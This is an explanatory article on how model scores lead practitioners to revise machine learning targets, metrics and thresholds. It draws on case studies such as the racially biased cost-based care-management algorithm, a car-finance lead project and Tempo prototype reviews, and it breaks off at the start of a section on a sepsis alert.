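# How measured model performance changes the goals practitioners set for machine learning systems

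## What is a goal for a machine learning system, and how can a score change it?

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions about new cases. A hospital may use it to find patients who are likely to get sicker, or a bank to find borrowers who are likely to repay. People set the system's goal by deciding what the program should predict and how good its predictions need to be. They usually revise this goal after they train a model and look at its scores or outputs. They may accept worse predictions, choose something else to predict, or conclude that they wanted something different all along.

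A goal revision is a change like this, which people make after seeing results. Often it is ordinary learning, but it can also be goal drift, in which the working goal moves away from what people wanted without anyone deciding that it should. Knowing what a goal consists of helps to tell the two apart.

### From purpose to threshold

A goal for a machine learning system starts as a purpose, which is what the people who want the system are trying to achieve, in their own words. Many American health systems, for example, run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so the health systems want it to go to the patients who will benefit most. They use commercial algorithms to choose those patients, and by industry estimates they and other payers apply such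 tools to roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with rare access to its inputs, its outputs and the variable its developer had trained it to predict.

A purpose refers to some quality in the world, called the construct, that people often cannot observe directly. Here the natural construct would be how much each patient benefits from the programme, but measuring that would require knowing how the patient would fare both with and without the extra help. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most, so the construct becomes healthcare need. That is already a substantial assumption, and training the algorithm does not test it.

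No database has a column for healthcare need, so the developer needed a proxy target, a recorded variable that the model learns to predict in place of the construct. The developer chose each patient's total medical costs in the following year, because sick people generate bills and insurers record bills carefully. Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning a purpose into a task that a model can learn. It comes up wherever the purpose contains a vague word. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff and settles for predicting applicants' sales figures, because sales are easier to monitor than personability.

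The next element is the metric, the number people use to judge the model's success. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it judged them on how accurately they predicted cost. This metric was based on the proxy target, so it shared any flaws in that target.

A threshold is a value that someone chooses on a scale. It may be the lowest value of the metric at which a team will accept a model, or the score at which an organisation acts. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

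AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a very common metric in this field, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives five patients, A to E, the risk scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and that A and C turn out to have high costs, which makes them the positive cases. Two positive and three negative cases make six pairs. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and C above D and E but below B. It therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so a team can compute AUROC before choosing a cut-off for action.

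### What data can test

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, set out a compact notation for the middle of this chain:

- Y* is the outcome that people care about and have not observed, here healthcare need.
- U is the set of outcomes that the dataset does record, such as costs, emergency visits, diagnoses and laboratory results.
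- Y = g(U) is the proxy target. The function g is the rule that builds it from the recorded outcomes. In the care-management algorithm, g picked out total cost and ignored the rest.
- X is the set of features, the information the model works from. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, and left out race.
- f is the model, and f(X) is its prediction of Y.

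Anyone with the data can test f, usually by holding back some patients during training, computing f(X) for them, and comparing it with the recorded Y. The result is the model's predictive performance. Testing g the same way would require comparing Y with Y*, which is not in the data. People therefore have to use their knowledge of the field to judge how closely a proxy target matches the construct, called its relevance.

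Even with more test data, the score will not reveal a fault in the labels because, as Passi and Barocas point out, the test cases normally get their labels by the same process as the training cases and so share the fault. If a doctor examined the five patients and found that A and D, rather than A and C, needed the most care, the same five scores would order only four of the six pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. The team would still report 0.83, because nobody had recorded the doctor's opinion.

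Social scientists have long used the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. They traditionally design the measure before collecting data. A learning scientist studying mathematical proficiency, for example, designs a test of it and then gives the test to students. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) contrast this with data science, where people mostly reuse existing records. They interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education and identified five criteria for a good target variable: validity, simplicity, portability, resource requirements and predictability.

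The score affects the choice of goal through predictability. When f performs poorly, people return to g and look for a different Y that the model can predict better. This may be sensible. Guo and colleagues cite the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians would ideally like a warning twelve hours ahead, but the early signs are sparse, and a reliable warning at six or three hours may do patients more good than an unreliable one at twelve. The difficulty is that the software prints a performance number after every run, while people who know the field have to debate relevance. A low AUROC shows that X does not predict this Y well, but not whether the next candidate is any closer to Y*.

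### How an audit exposed the cost label

The care-management algorithm performed well on its proxy target, cost. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs. Average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. A team checking the cost predictions for racial bias would have found very little.

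Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the number of active chronic conditions in their medical records. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than White patients with the same score when measured by blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

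The cause was g. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate Black patients' needs. To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

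The audit built a second proxy from other parts of U rather than testing g on data, and the case for preferring that proxy rests on medical judgement. The count of conditions also has a weakness, since a diagnosis normally enters the record only once a patient has seen a clinician. People who get less care may therefore look healthier in the record than they are. If so, the count probably understated the gap, and the laboratory results give some independent support. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) conclude that no routine check will reveal a wrong target. Someone has to state what the algorithm ought to predict and then judge the algorithm against that.

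To see how much the choice of label (another word for the proxy target) mattered, the 2019 study trained three new models that differed only in Y. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each row below describes the patients one model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

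| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model outperforms the others on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a team cannot choose a label by comparing predictive performance. A team that looked only at the first column of results would keep the cost model. The differences in performance are fairly modest, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

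The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement on a health measure was expected because the new label included health, but the size of the reduction is still striking given that the modelling technique did not change. This was a first experiment, with a product change planned for a later round of development.

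Whether cost was the wrong target depends on the purpose of the programmes. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable because the programmes exist partly to save money. But they add that the programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises, and that they increase some other spending, such as primary care and help at home. On that evidence, even a health system that cared only about money would have had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the target. Cost was a poor measure of need from the start, and nobody had manipulated the figures, as people do in the familiar cases of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure goes bad once it becomes a target.

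### Three depths of revision

Revisions differ in how much of the goal they change. The smallest revision changes only the threshold. The hospital could have admitted everyone above the 95th percentile instead of the 97th, and more patients would have got help, but the algorithm would still have ranked them by expected cost. In the simulation, the fairer selection raised the share of Black patients at every threshold above the 50th percentile, so moving the threshold within that range would not have removed the fault.

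A deeper revision changes the measure, which can mean the metric, the proxy target or both. A team might keep training a model on cost but start judging it by the chronic conditions it captures. The manufacturer's experiment went further and replaced the proxy target, but the purpose was still to find patients who need more care.

The deepest revision changes the system's purpose. For example, a health system might notice how well its model predicts cost and decide that the programme is really for controlling spending. Cost would then be a far more defensible target, even though the code and scores had not changed. Such a revision is easy to miss because it may leave no record outside the minutes of a meeting. The purpose can also change when a team replaces its target with one it can predict, and the new target serves a somewhat different purpose. Passi and Barocas observed a corporate team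 replace its target in this way in a car-financing project.

The depth of a revision is a poor guide to its merit. A hospital may have good reasons to rethink what a programme is for, and a small change of threshold can do real harm. The evidence behind the revision matters more. The change to the cost label began with evidence about patients' health, which bears on the link between Y and Y*, whereas a team that changes its label because the AUROC was low has evidence only about the link between X and Y.

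### Where the standard process puts goal setting

Practitioners have long known that this work is iterative. The best-known description is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a consortium of companies including DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR developed in the late 1990s. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Its diagram has arrows running back and forth between phases and a circle around the whole, and the text explains that lessons from one project can prompt new, often more focused business questions.

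Yet the guide places goal setting in the first phase. The analyst writes down a business goal, such as increasing catalogue sales to existing customers, and a data mining goal, such as predicting how many widgets a customer will buy. The analyst also sets success criteria for both, for instance a certain level of predictive accuracy. Teams that neglect this step, the guide warns, may spend their effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". In the later evaluation phase, the team checks whether the model meets the business objectives and whether they have overlooked an important issue. The guide also recommends updating the project plan after every phase. But it mostly treats the objectives as the fixed standard for these reviews and leaves new questions for the next project.

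Later models have kept much of this order. In *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2022) propose that analysts finish the requirements before data scientists choose the data, and that each project define its own loops back to earlier stages. In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues departed further from CRISP-DM with a taxonomy that adds "goal exploration", the search for business goals that data could serve, and "result exploration", which connects findings back to those goals. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, used that taxonomy to sort tests of AI assistants and agents for data science. Most tests concentrated on tasks with the goal already given, such as building a model for a predetermined target, and only a few gave much weight to open-ended exploration.

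People who say they use the diagram do not always follow it in practice. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) describes a survey of 13 professionals. Most applied CRISP-DM consistently, but some reported poor alignment with business objectives in the first phase, where the team tended to explore the data instead. Passi and Barocas think the standard guidance barely explains the hardest part, which is how to convert business objectives into a data mining problem. In the company where they did their fieldwork, people were still negotiating what the problem was well after the project had begun.

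## What happens to the goal when the model scores badly?

The company was a large American e-commerce and media business that owned many smaller firms. One of the researchers worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes. Passi and Barocas saw people redefine the problem in several projects, and chose to describe the car-finance project because the redefinition was especially easy to see there.

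### How "lead quality" became a credit score

The project belonged to a subsidiary that sells leads to car dealers. A lead is a record of someone who wants to buy a car on credit but has a low credit score, roughly 300 to 600, or very little credit history. Dealers may stop buying leads if too few turn into sales, so the subsidiary's project manager asked the data science team to help improve lead quality.

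Nobody had a settled definition of lead quality. Some people thought it depended on the lead's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead is one that brings the dealer business, which they took to mean a person the dealer could finance. Dealers have different approval rules, so someone one dealer turns down may get a loan from another. The task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to approve them, and the dealers' decisions served as the proxy target.

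The subsidiary processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to report which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and advised the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

They settled on credit scores, which matter a great deal in lending decisions. US law barred the subsidiary from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges, supplied by other firms, for about a tenth of its leads. Where available, the ranges improved predictions of who would get finance. They planned to have a model predict the range for everyone else.

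The suppliers had divided scores into different ranges, so one might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. While a data scientist was reconciling the ranges, the business analysts said the model only had to predict whether a score was above or below 500, because market research and conventional wisdom in the industry both suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan.

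Lead quality had come to mean financeability, then a dealer's decision, and finally a credit score above 500. Each step was reasonable, but together they changed who counted as a good lead. Under the matching plan, a person with a score of 480 could still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people, but with the cutoff, the company would have treated that person as impossible to finance. Passi and Barocas do not think the matching plan was clearly fairer. It would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences, whereas the cutoff might have led dealers to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked. The teams did not explicitly discuss the ethics of either version.

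### What the bad score changed

Missing data drove the changes up to this point. The model's accuracy became a problem only after the teams had adopted the cutoff of 500. Many leads had a range of 476–525, so they could fall on either side of it. The data scientist tried several ways of separating them, but the accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip.

The team kept the target and looked for better inputs. It added free tax data by postcode, which did not help. It considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether the data would help without buying it first, and decided against it. Two months later the project stopped.

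Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, describe the same project under different pseudonyms and add another step. The data scientist raised accuracy to 76% by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. The target and the metric stayed the same, but the deleted leads were the hardest cases and the closest to the line the business cared about. In use, such leads could not have been filtered out, because their scores would have been unknown. The data scientist acknowledged the solution was imperfect. The business team was unimpressed by the accuracy figure, could not follow how the model reached its decisions, and did not trust it enough for a pilot test.

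Afterwards, a business analyst explained the failure by saying that people have bad credit for a thousand reasons, such as gambling, divorce or a previously unstable income, and that the company could not record most of them. A model might distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but distinguishing low scores from slightly higher ones was much harder.

This explains well why the model could not predict scores above 500, but not why the company could not find better leads for its dealers, which was the original purpose. As Passi and Barocas point out, the analyst was judging the project by its latest formulation. The teams had chosen each proxy deliberately, but nobody had decided that sorting people around a score of 500 was now the aim, so this looks like a mild case of goal drift. However, one interview is weak evidence that the purpose had changed. The analyst may simply have been describing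 the last technical obstacle.

A second project at the company, which aimed to predict which customers of another subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions, went differently. Passi and Jackson report that only about 20% of the customers flagged by one of the team's two models, and 30% of those flagged by the other, went on to cancel. The director of data science was disappointed. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said those expectations were "shattered".

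The scores did not improve, but the data scientists grew less disappointed. They argued that customers leave for reasons that no dataset contains, and that some correct predictions were better than none. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by their probability of leaving. The director said openly that this would play down the 30% figure and emphasize how the business could still use the results. The business analysts agreed to try the list in a pilot.

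The team kept the same target here but changed the metric and the form of the output. Whether that was wise depends on the share of all customers who cancel, which the percentages leave out. If that share is 5%, a list on which 30% cancel lets staff reach six times as many of these customers per call as calling at random. If it is 25%, the list lets them reach only 1.2 times as many and is hardly worth having.

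### Fifteen data scientists describe their own revisions

Both projects come from one company. In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a broader group of eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as choosing a target for a model that finds the most seriously ill patients in an emergency room. The researchers showed them how well a model predicted each candidate target and asked again which target was best.

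The five criteria that emerged from these interviews often conflicted. The head of a data science team at an education company considered an essay-scoring model with several targets, which would have been more valid, but chose a simpler one because the code was fragile. The developer of a maths tutoring platform was short of test results for checking its models but did not want more tests because of their resource requirements, in this case pupils' time. A data scientist in animal health used coarse information for the sake of portability, because it would be available in different clinics.

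The data scientists were much more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. They accepted a looser fit between target and construct when the stakes seemed low, or when they could compensate elsewhere, for example by adjusting the user interface. Several had hard cutoffs for predictive performance. One used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project.

Guerdan and colleagues call this flexibility "elasticity". They think performance standards are more rigid because performance fits into a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. A cutoff such as 0.7 is easy to apply, but it has no special connection to a project's purpose. A score of 0.7 might be enough for deciding whom to phone with a reminder but far too low for deciding who gets surgery.

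The interviews also revealed five strategies for constructing or changing a target.

**Piggybacking** means borrowing a formulation that others have used. The essay-scoring team adopted the most prominent metric in its field, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of marks and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The most accurate model gave plenty of twos, threes, fours and fives but almost never a six, the top mark. Marks near the middle keep the penalties small, so a model can score well on this metric without ever giving the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times in pursuit of a perfect score. The team then switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against some chance of getting full marks.

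**Composing** combines several outcomes into one target. A data scientist wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, but thought that school grades alone would also reflect other causes of success. The data scientist instead predicted each student's grades from standardised test scores and treated the difference between actual and predicted grades as work ethic, so a student whose grades were lower than predicted would get a low value. Composing can make a target hard to explain. Another data scientist dropped a combined measure of student engagement because colleagues distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new product features.

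**Swapping** replaces one outcome with another. A data scientist predicting health complications of diabetes first chose a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was more strongly related to the available laboratory values. The new target was controversial because some of those values were closely related to the definition of the outcome. Such a model may score well partly because its inputs already contain much of the answer. The data scientist tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical use.

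**Bridging** substitutes a plentiful, easily collected outcome for a trusted but scarce one, and checks the first against the second. The tutoring developer wanted to know whether rewritten material helped weak readers but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Pupils' behaviour in an early lesson of the software predicted those scores reasonably well, so the team used it to estimate reading ability at the other schools.

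**Refining** makes smaller changes to a definition. The data scientist in animal health needed a rule for deciding from records whether, say, a dog had diabetes, but the vets could not state one. Together they looked at animals the current rule had mislabelled, added a condition such as a white blood cell count, and tried again. They stopped after 20 to 30 rounds, with about 10% of cases still mislabelled.

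Of these examples, only the swap to kidney function clearly began with a poor predictive score. Students' behaviour exposed the fault in the essay scorer, and the other changes came from missing data or from doubts about what a variable measured. Missing data also caused the car-finance team's move to credit scores, which Guerdan and colleagues count as a swap. A bad score is one of several reasons for changing a target, though it seems to be a tempting one. The researchers found signs in several projects of what they call "standard erosion", in which people lower their standards of validity to gain performance or simplicity.

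One project ended even though its model scored well. A data scientist was building a tool to flag patients in general care who might have coeliac disease, and the first model predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already seemed ill, while the tool was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The data used to evaluate the model came from the same selected patients, so the accuracy figure didn't measure how well it would work for everyone else. The team couldn't find a workaround and dropped the project.

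### A theory of disappointing results

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the organisation researchers Richard Cyert and James March assumed that managers cannot weigh up every possible option, so they simplify by setting an aspiration level, the performance they regard as good enough. Managers mostly carry on as before when results are above this level, but when results fall below it, they search for something to change. They begin close to the problem and to their current practice, and stop at the first option that looks satisfactory. Greve, in *Structuring the situation* (2023), counts well over 200 studies that test this model, most of them about company profits.

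The aspiration level also moves. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write Cyert and March's rule as follows:

A(t) = a1·A(t−1) + a2·P(t−1) + a3·C(t−1)

Here A(t) is the new aspiration, A(t−1) the previous one, P(t−1) the organisation's own past performance, and C(t−1) the past performance of comparable organisations. The weights a1, a2 and a3 add up to one. Luo and Shinkle (2024) interpret them as how much attention each reference point gets.

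Suppose a team hoped for an AUROC of 0.80, its model reached 0.62, and similar models elsewhere reached 0.70. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new aspiration is:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.400 + 0.186 + 0.140 = 0.726

The team now hopes for about 0.73, which its model still misses, so it keeps searching. If neither its own results nor anyone else's improve, the aspiration falls to 0.689 in the next round and eventually settles at 0.652. It stays above the model's score of 0.62 only because the team pays some attention to other people's models. If the team ignored them and gave a weight of 0.5 each to its own past aspiration and its own performance, its aspiration would eventually fall to 0.62, and it would be satisfied with its current model.

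Tests of the rule support the factors it includes better than its exact form. In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) used data from a company and found that past aspirations, performance and comparison with similar units all affected new aspirations. The comparison apparently mattered because managers tried to reduce differences between units.

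Sinha and colleagues tested the rule on teams of business students who ran 336 simulated battery companies and set their own sales targets. The weights added up to about 0.78 rather than one, and the weight on the previous aspiration was negative. The simulation bankrupted companies that badly or repeatedly missed their targets, so teams that had aimed too high had a strong reason to aim lower next time. A machine learning team that risks losing its funding might do the same, but these studies cover sales and finance, and the weights evidently depend on the setting.

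How a team changes its goal after a low score may also depend on the people involved. Theobald et al. (2025) found that self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to succeed, plays a central part in how much individuals revise their goals after success or failure. Two teams whose models both score 0.62 might therefore respond differently, one by lowering its threshold and the other by trying again.

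In machine learning projects, the threshold moves as the rule describes, as when data scientists come to accept 30% after hoping for much more. The wider theory also covers the search that follows a shortfall. The car-finance team began its search with nearby options, as the theory predicts, looking to other models and free data.

The rule does not cover a change of target. Greve distinguishes the goal dimension, which is what a goal is about, from the aspiration level, which is how much is enough. The rule updates only the level. The diabetes project changed the dimension when it moved from cardiovascular to kidney outcomes. A team can report AUROC before and after such a move, but the two numbers measure success at different tasks, so an increase does not mean the team has got better at its original task.

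The theory and the interviews together suggest why targets change. According to the rule, a team that keeps missing its threshold will gradually lower it, but some of the data scientists had a fixed cutoff. If a team cannot lower its threshold and better data are too expensive, it can only change the target or give up. A team that stops searching at the first satisfactory option will then tend to choose the first target that passes the cutoff, even if a later one would have fitted the purpose better. This is an inference, and fifteen interviews cannot establish how often it happens. Measuring how strongly scores influence people to choose predictable targets takes a controlled experiment.

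People may also change which measure they care about. In *Reluctant to change*, Audia and Brion (2006) asked participants to play a manager who receives two performance measures, one more important than the other. Participants gave the secondary measure more importance only when it was high and the primary one was low, and this made them less inclined to change anything. A field study gave similar results. The researchers attribute the pattern to self-enhancement, the wish to see oneself as competent.

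The data scientists who stopped emphasising accuracy in the subscription project may have done something similar. They also had a good practical argument, since a ranked list is more useful than a set of labels to staff who can phone only some customers. But they made that argument after they saw the 30%, which makes it less convincing.

Greve adds that turning a broad goal into a number typically narrows people's attention to that number, which fits the analyst who explained the car-finance failure in terms of credit scores. Greve regards it as an open question whether a shortfall could also have the opposite effect and make people look again at the parts of the goal they do not measure.

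### The case for improvising

Guerdan and colleagues describe how data scientists choose a target as bricolage, anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever materials are at hand. They do not conclude that data scientists should fix their targets in advance and stick to them. To choose the best target before starting, data scientists would have to foresee how the available records will behave, and they usually discover this only by working with the records.

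On this view, the constraints can lead people to targets they would not otherwise have considered. The tutoring developer said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test results for everyone. Because it could not, it found a measure of reading ability in a lesson pupils were already doing. The vets could not have written down their definition of diabetes at the start, because they worked it out by looking at the cases each version got wrong. Passi and Barocas are similarly sympathetic to the people they studied. They regard every translation of a business goal into a data problem as imperfect, and want teams to pay attention to the consequences of the one they choose.

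In each of the successful examples, someone compared the new target with evidence other than the model's score on that target. The kidney swap had no such comparison, and the outcome was chosen because the model could predict it. The tutoring team had real test results from some schools, and the vets had clinical notes. The data scientist who invented the measure of work ethic later taught a first-year class and noticed that students with low predicted values were more willing to copy homework. The predictions also closely matched which students stayed in college and graduated. This is evidence about work ethic, though not proof that the measure captures it, since students also drop out because of illness or lack of money.

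The examples probably show improvisation at its best. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks, and many of the creative solutions came from very experienced people describing their own work. Less experienced data scientists may know fewer strategies and check validity less carefully. Trying many targets also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck.

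Even an experienced person can miss a good option. After the coeliac project ended, its data scientist came across case-control methods, which biostatisticians use to compare people who have a disease with people who do not. According to Guerdan and colleagues, these methods were tailor-made for the problem that had stopped the project, but the data scientist had trained in machine learning and had not known about them.

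## What do domain experts change after they examine a working prototype?

A model can predict its target accurately and still be useless to a clinician or recruiter who could have made the same predictions without it. A performance score measures how well predictions match what happened later, but domain experts (people who know the field where the model will be used) also compare the predictions with what they already knew.

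*Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented data scientist and clinician and real records of about 6,000 hospital patients. Its example model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.76, above the 0.7 cutoff that one of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees used. But a model with only three variables does about as well, and two of the three concern past admissions. Patients with more than 20 past admissions are over three times as likely to return as the average patient, a risk their clinicians would already recognize without a model.

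### How Tempo builds a prototype

Tempo is open-source software for making predictions from time-stamped records, such as hospital visits or web browsing. Its designers wanted experts to criticise a rough model early, before a team had committed itself to one version of the task. To build a model, a data scientist specifies four things:

- the moments at which the model makes a prediction, such as every hospital discharge
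- a filter that leaves out some people or moments
- the input variables
- the target.

Guo and colleagues' notation has no symbol for the moments or the filter, which determine when the model makes predictions and about whom.

The data scientist writes each choice as a short query. For example, `count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}` counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit. A clinician can more or less read this query, which is rarely true of the equivalent database code. Tempo then trains a model, by default with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

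Experts can examine the result through subgroups, sets of cases that fit a simple rule, such as patients with a history of depression and a recent admission. The software searches for subgroups in which the outcome or the model's errors are unusually common. Some of the many possible subgroups will look unusual by chance, so the software searches for them in one part of the data and displays their figures from another.

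Tempo also checks whether a few inputs explain most of a model's performance. It trains a second model on the five most important inputs and displays an alert if this small model reaches at least 95% of the full model's performance. If the full model has an AUROC of 0.76, the small model would need about 0.72 to trigger the alert. The alert may mean that some inputs almost determine the answer, or that the data include cases the team should have left out. The alert is less informative about weak models, at least if AUROC is the measure, because random guessing scores 0.5, which is more than 95% of a full model's score of 0.52.

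### A readmission model that surprised nobody

In the longest of three case studies, Sivaraman and colleagues spent three months working with researchers in pharmacy and biomedical informatics. The team wanted to predict which home care patients would soon return to the hospital. The evidence is mixed on how well home care prevents readmissions, so a good prediction might help clinicians decide when to recommend home care and which patients to watch.

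The team had records of 7,537 patients from a regional hospital system. At each discharge, the first model predicted whether the patient would return to hospital 2 to 30 days later. It used 23 of about 40 planned inputs, covering demographics and medical history, and had an AUROC of 0.585, only a little better than guessing.

The researchers showed this model to two more experts in meetings of about half an hour each. Both approved of the target, since hospitals try hard to avoid readmissions within 30 days. But according to Tempo's alert, a history of heart failure, kidney disease and cancer was enough to predict readmission. One expert, who worked in pharmacy and had some experience of predictive modelling, called this completely unsurprising and suggested looking for preventable causes, such as an electrolyte abnormality or a patient not taking prescribed drugs.

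The expert was objecting to a model that scored poorly, and a five-variable model needed an AUROC of only 0.556 to set off the alert. But the objection would also have applied to a model that reached 0.9 by identifying the same seriously ill patients, because its results would have been just as unsurprising.

The team responded by looking for what drove readmission within a single disease. It limited the model to the 1,849 patients with kidney disease, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. Sivaraman and colleagues think the small sample was the likely cause. The restriction probably also made the task harder, because kidney disease had been one of the few inputs that worked, and it cannot distinguish between patients who all have it. The lower score is therefore a poor reason to think the expert's question was worse than the original one, though the team could not answer it with these data.

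The pharmacy expert then noticed that days spent in hospital over the previous six months influenced many predictions, and proposed asking instead which patients should not have gone into home care. Some people who had needed frequent care might do better in a skilled nursing facility.

The other expert, a clinical pharmacist, asked what clinicians could do with the answer. Where a patient goes after hospital depends heavily on insurance coverage, so a clinician may see that home care is unsuitable but have no alternative to offer. The pharmacist suggested using the model to "make a better argument" to insurers about the discharge decision.

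This changed both the purpose of the model and the people the team had to convince. In the revised plan, the team would include patients who entered home care or a skilled nursing facility within three days of discharge. It would use the destination as an input and look for the types of patient whose predictions it affected most. An insurer might not find that persuasive, because hospitals do not choose destinations at random, and patients who go to nursing facilities may differ from the others in ways that are not in the records. Showing that a patient would have done better elsewhere is as hard as measuring who benefits from a care-management programme.

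The team did not find a workable model, but Sivaraman and colleagues consider the prototypes helpful because these quickly showed that two versions were unpromising and left more time for alternatives.

### Leaving out the cases that everyone can predict

In another case, four experts from a large hospital system examined models for sepsis treatment, which the researchers had trained on records of about 14,000 intensive care patients. The first model predicted whether a patient would receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the next eight hours. An expert in medical data analysis looked at the subgroups with the most positive predictions and saw that all of them involved earlier vasopressor use. The model was mostly identifying patients whom clinicians already knew to be on the drugs.

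The analyst excluded patients who had received vasopressors in the previous eight hours. A colleague then kept only the moments at which a patient had never received them, and accuracy rose slightly. The model still predicted vasopressor use, but the goal was now to predict who would need to start the drugs rather than who would be on them. These experts removed the cases in which a prediction was least useful, whereas the data scientist in the car-finance project had improved accuracy by removing the borderline cases that mattered most to the business.

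A clinician who examined the revised model found most of its subgroups plausible but doubted that a history of gout would convince anyone to start vasopressors. The clinician suggested explaining the model's behaviour in terms doctors normally use, even if the model used other variables. That would make the predictions easier to accept, but it might also hide the model's use of gout from the doctors most likely to object to it.

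In the remaining case, a start-up with a browser extension for managing tabs wanted to predict whether users would come back to a tab, so that the extension could bring it up again or close it. The researchers built one model for returns after at least five minutes and another for returns after at least an hour. Both had an AUROC of around 0.7. A machine learning specialist at the company had expected a higher score, because people make most of their visits to a small number of pages. During the meeting, the group tested this idea by predicting returns to a website instead of a tab, and the AUROC rose to 0.83.

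The team treated the new target as a check and went back to tabs, which the product managed, though a team that cared mainly about the score might have adopted the new target. The product manager thought the short-term habits that the five-minute model seemed to detect were less useful for the product, and asked for a window with an upper limit. The next model predicted returns between one and five hours later, when it would be worth keeping a tab open. It was about as accurate overall as the earlier models, but tended to be less accurate on the subgroups most likely to return.

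Sivaraman and colleagues describe all three cases as exploratory. They did most of the data cleaning and early modelling themselves, and they had no control group of teams working without Tempo. The cases are good evidence of what these experts objected to, but the experts might have raised the same objections after seeing a few slides. The researchers also did not test whether the revised models led to better decisions.

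### An earlier sepsis alert that doctors found less helpful

Experts often see a model only after a team has finished it and put it to use, as happened with two successive sepsis alerts at the University of Pennsylvania Health System. *Development, implementation, and impact of an automated early warning and response system* (Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues, 2015) explains that the hospitals wanted the first alert because staff had recognised only 20% of the severe sepsis cases admitted from the emergency department, judging by their notes in patients' charts.

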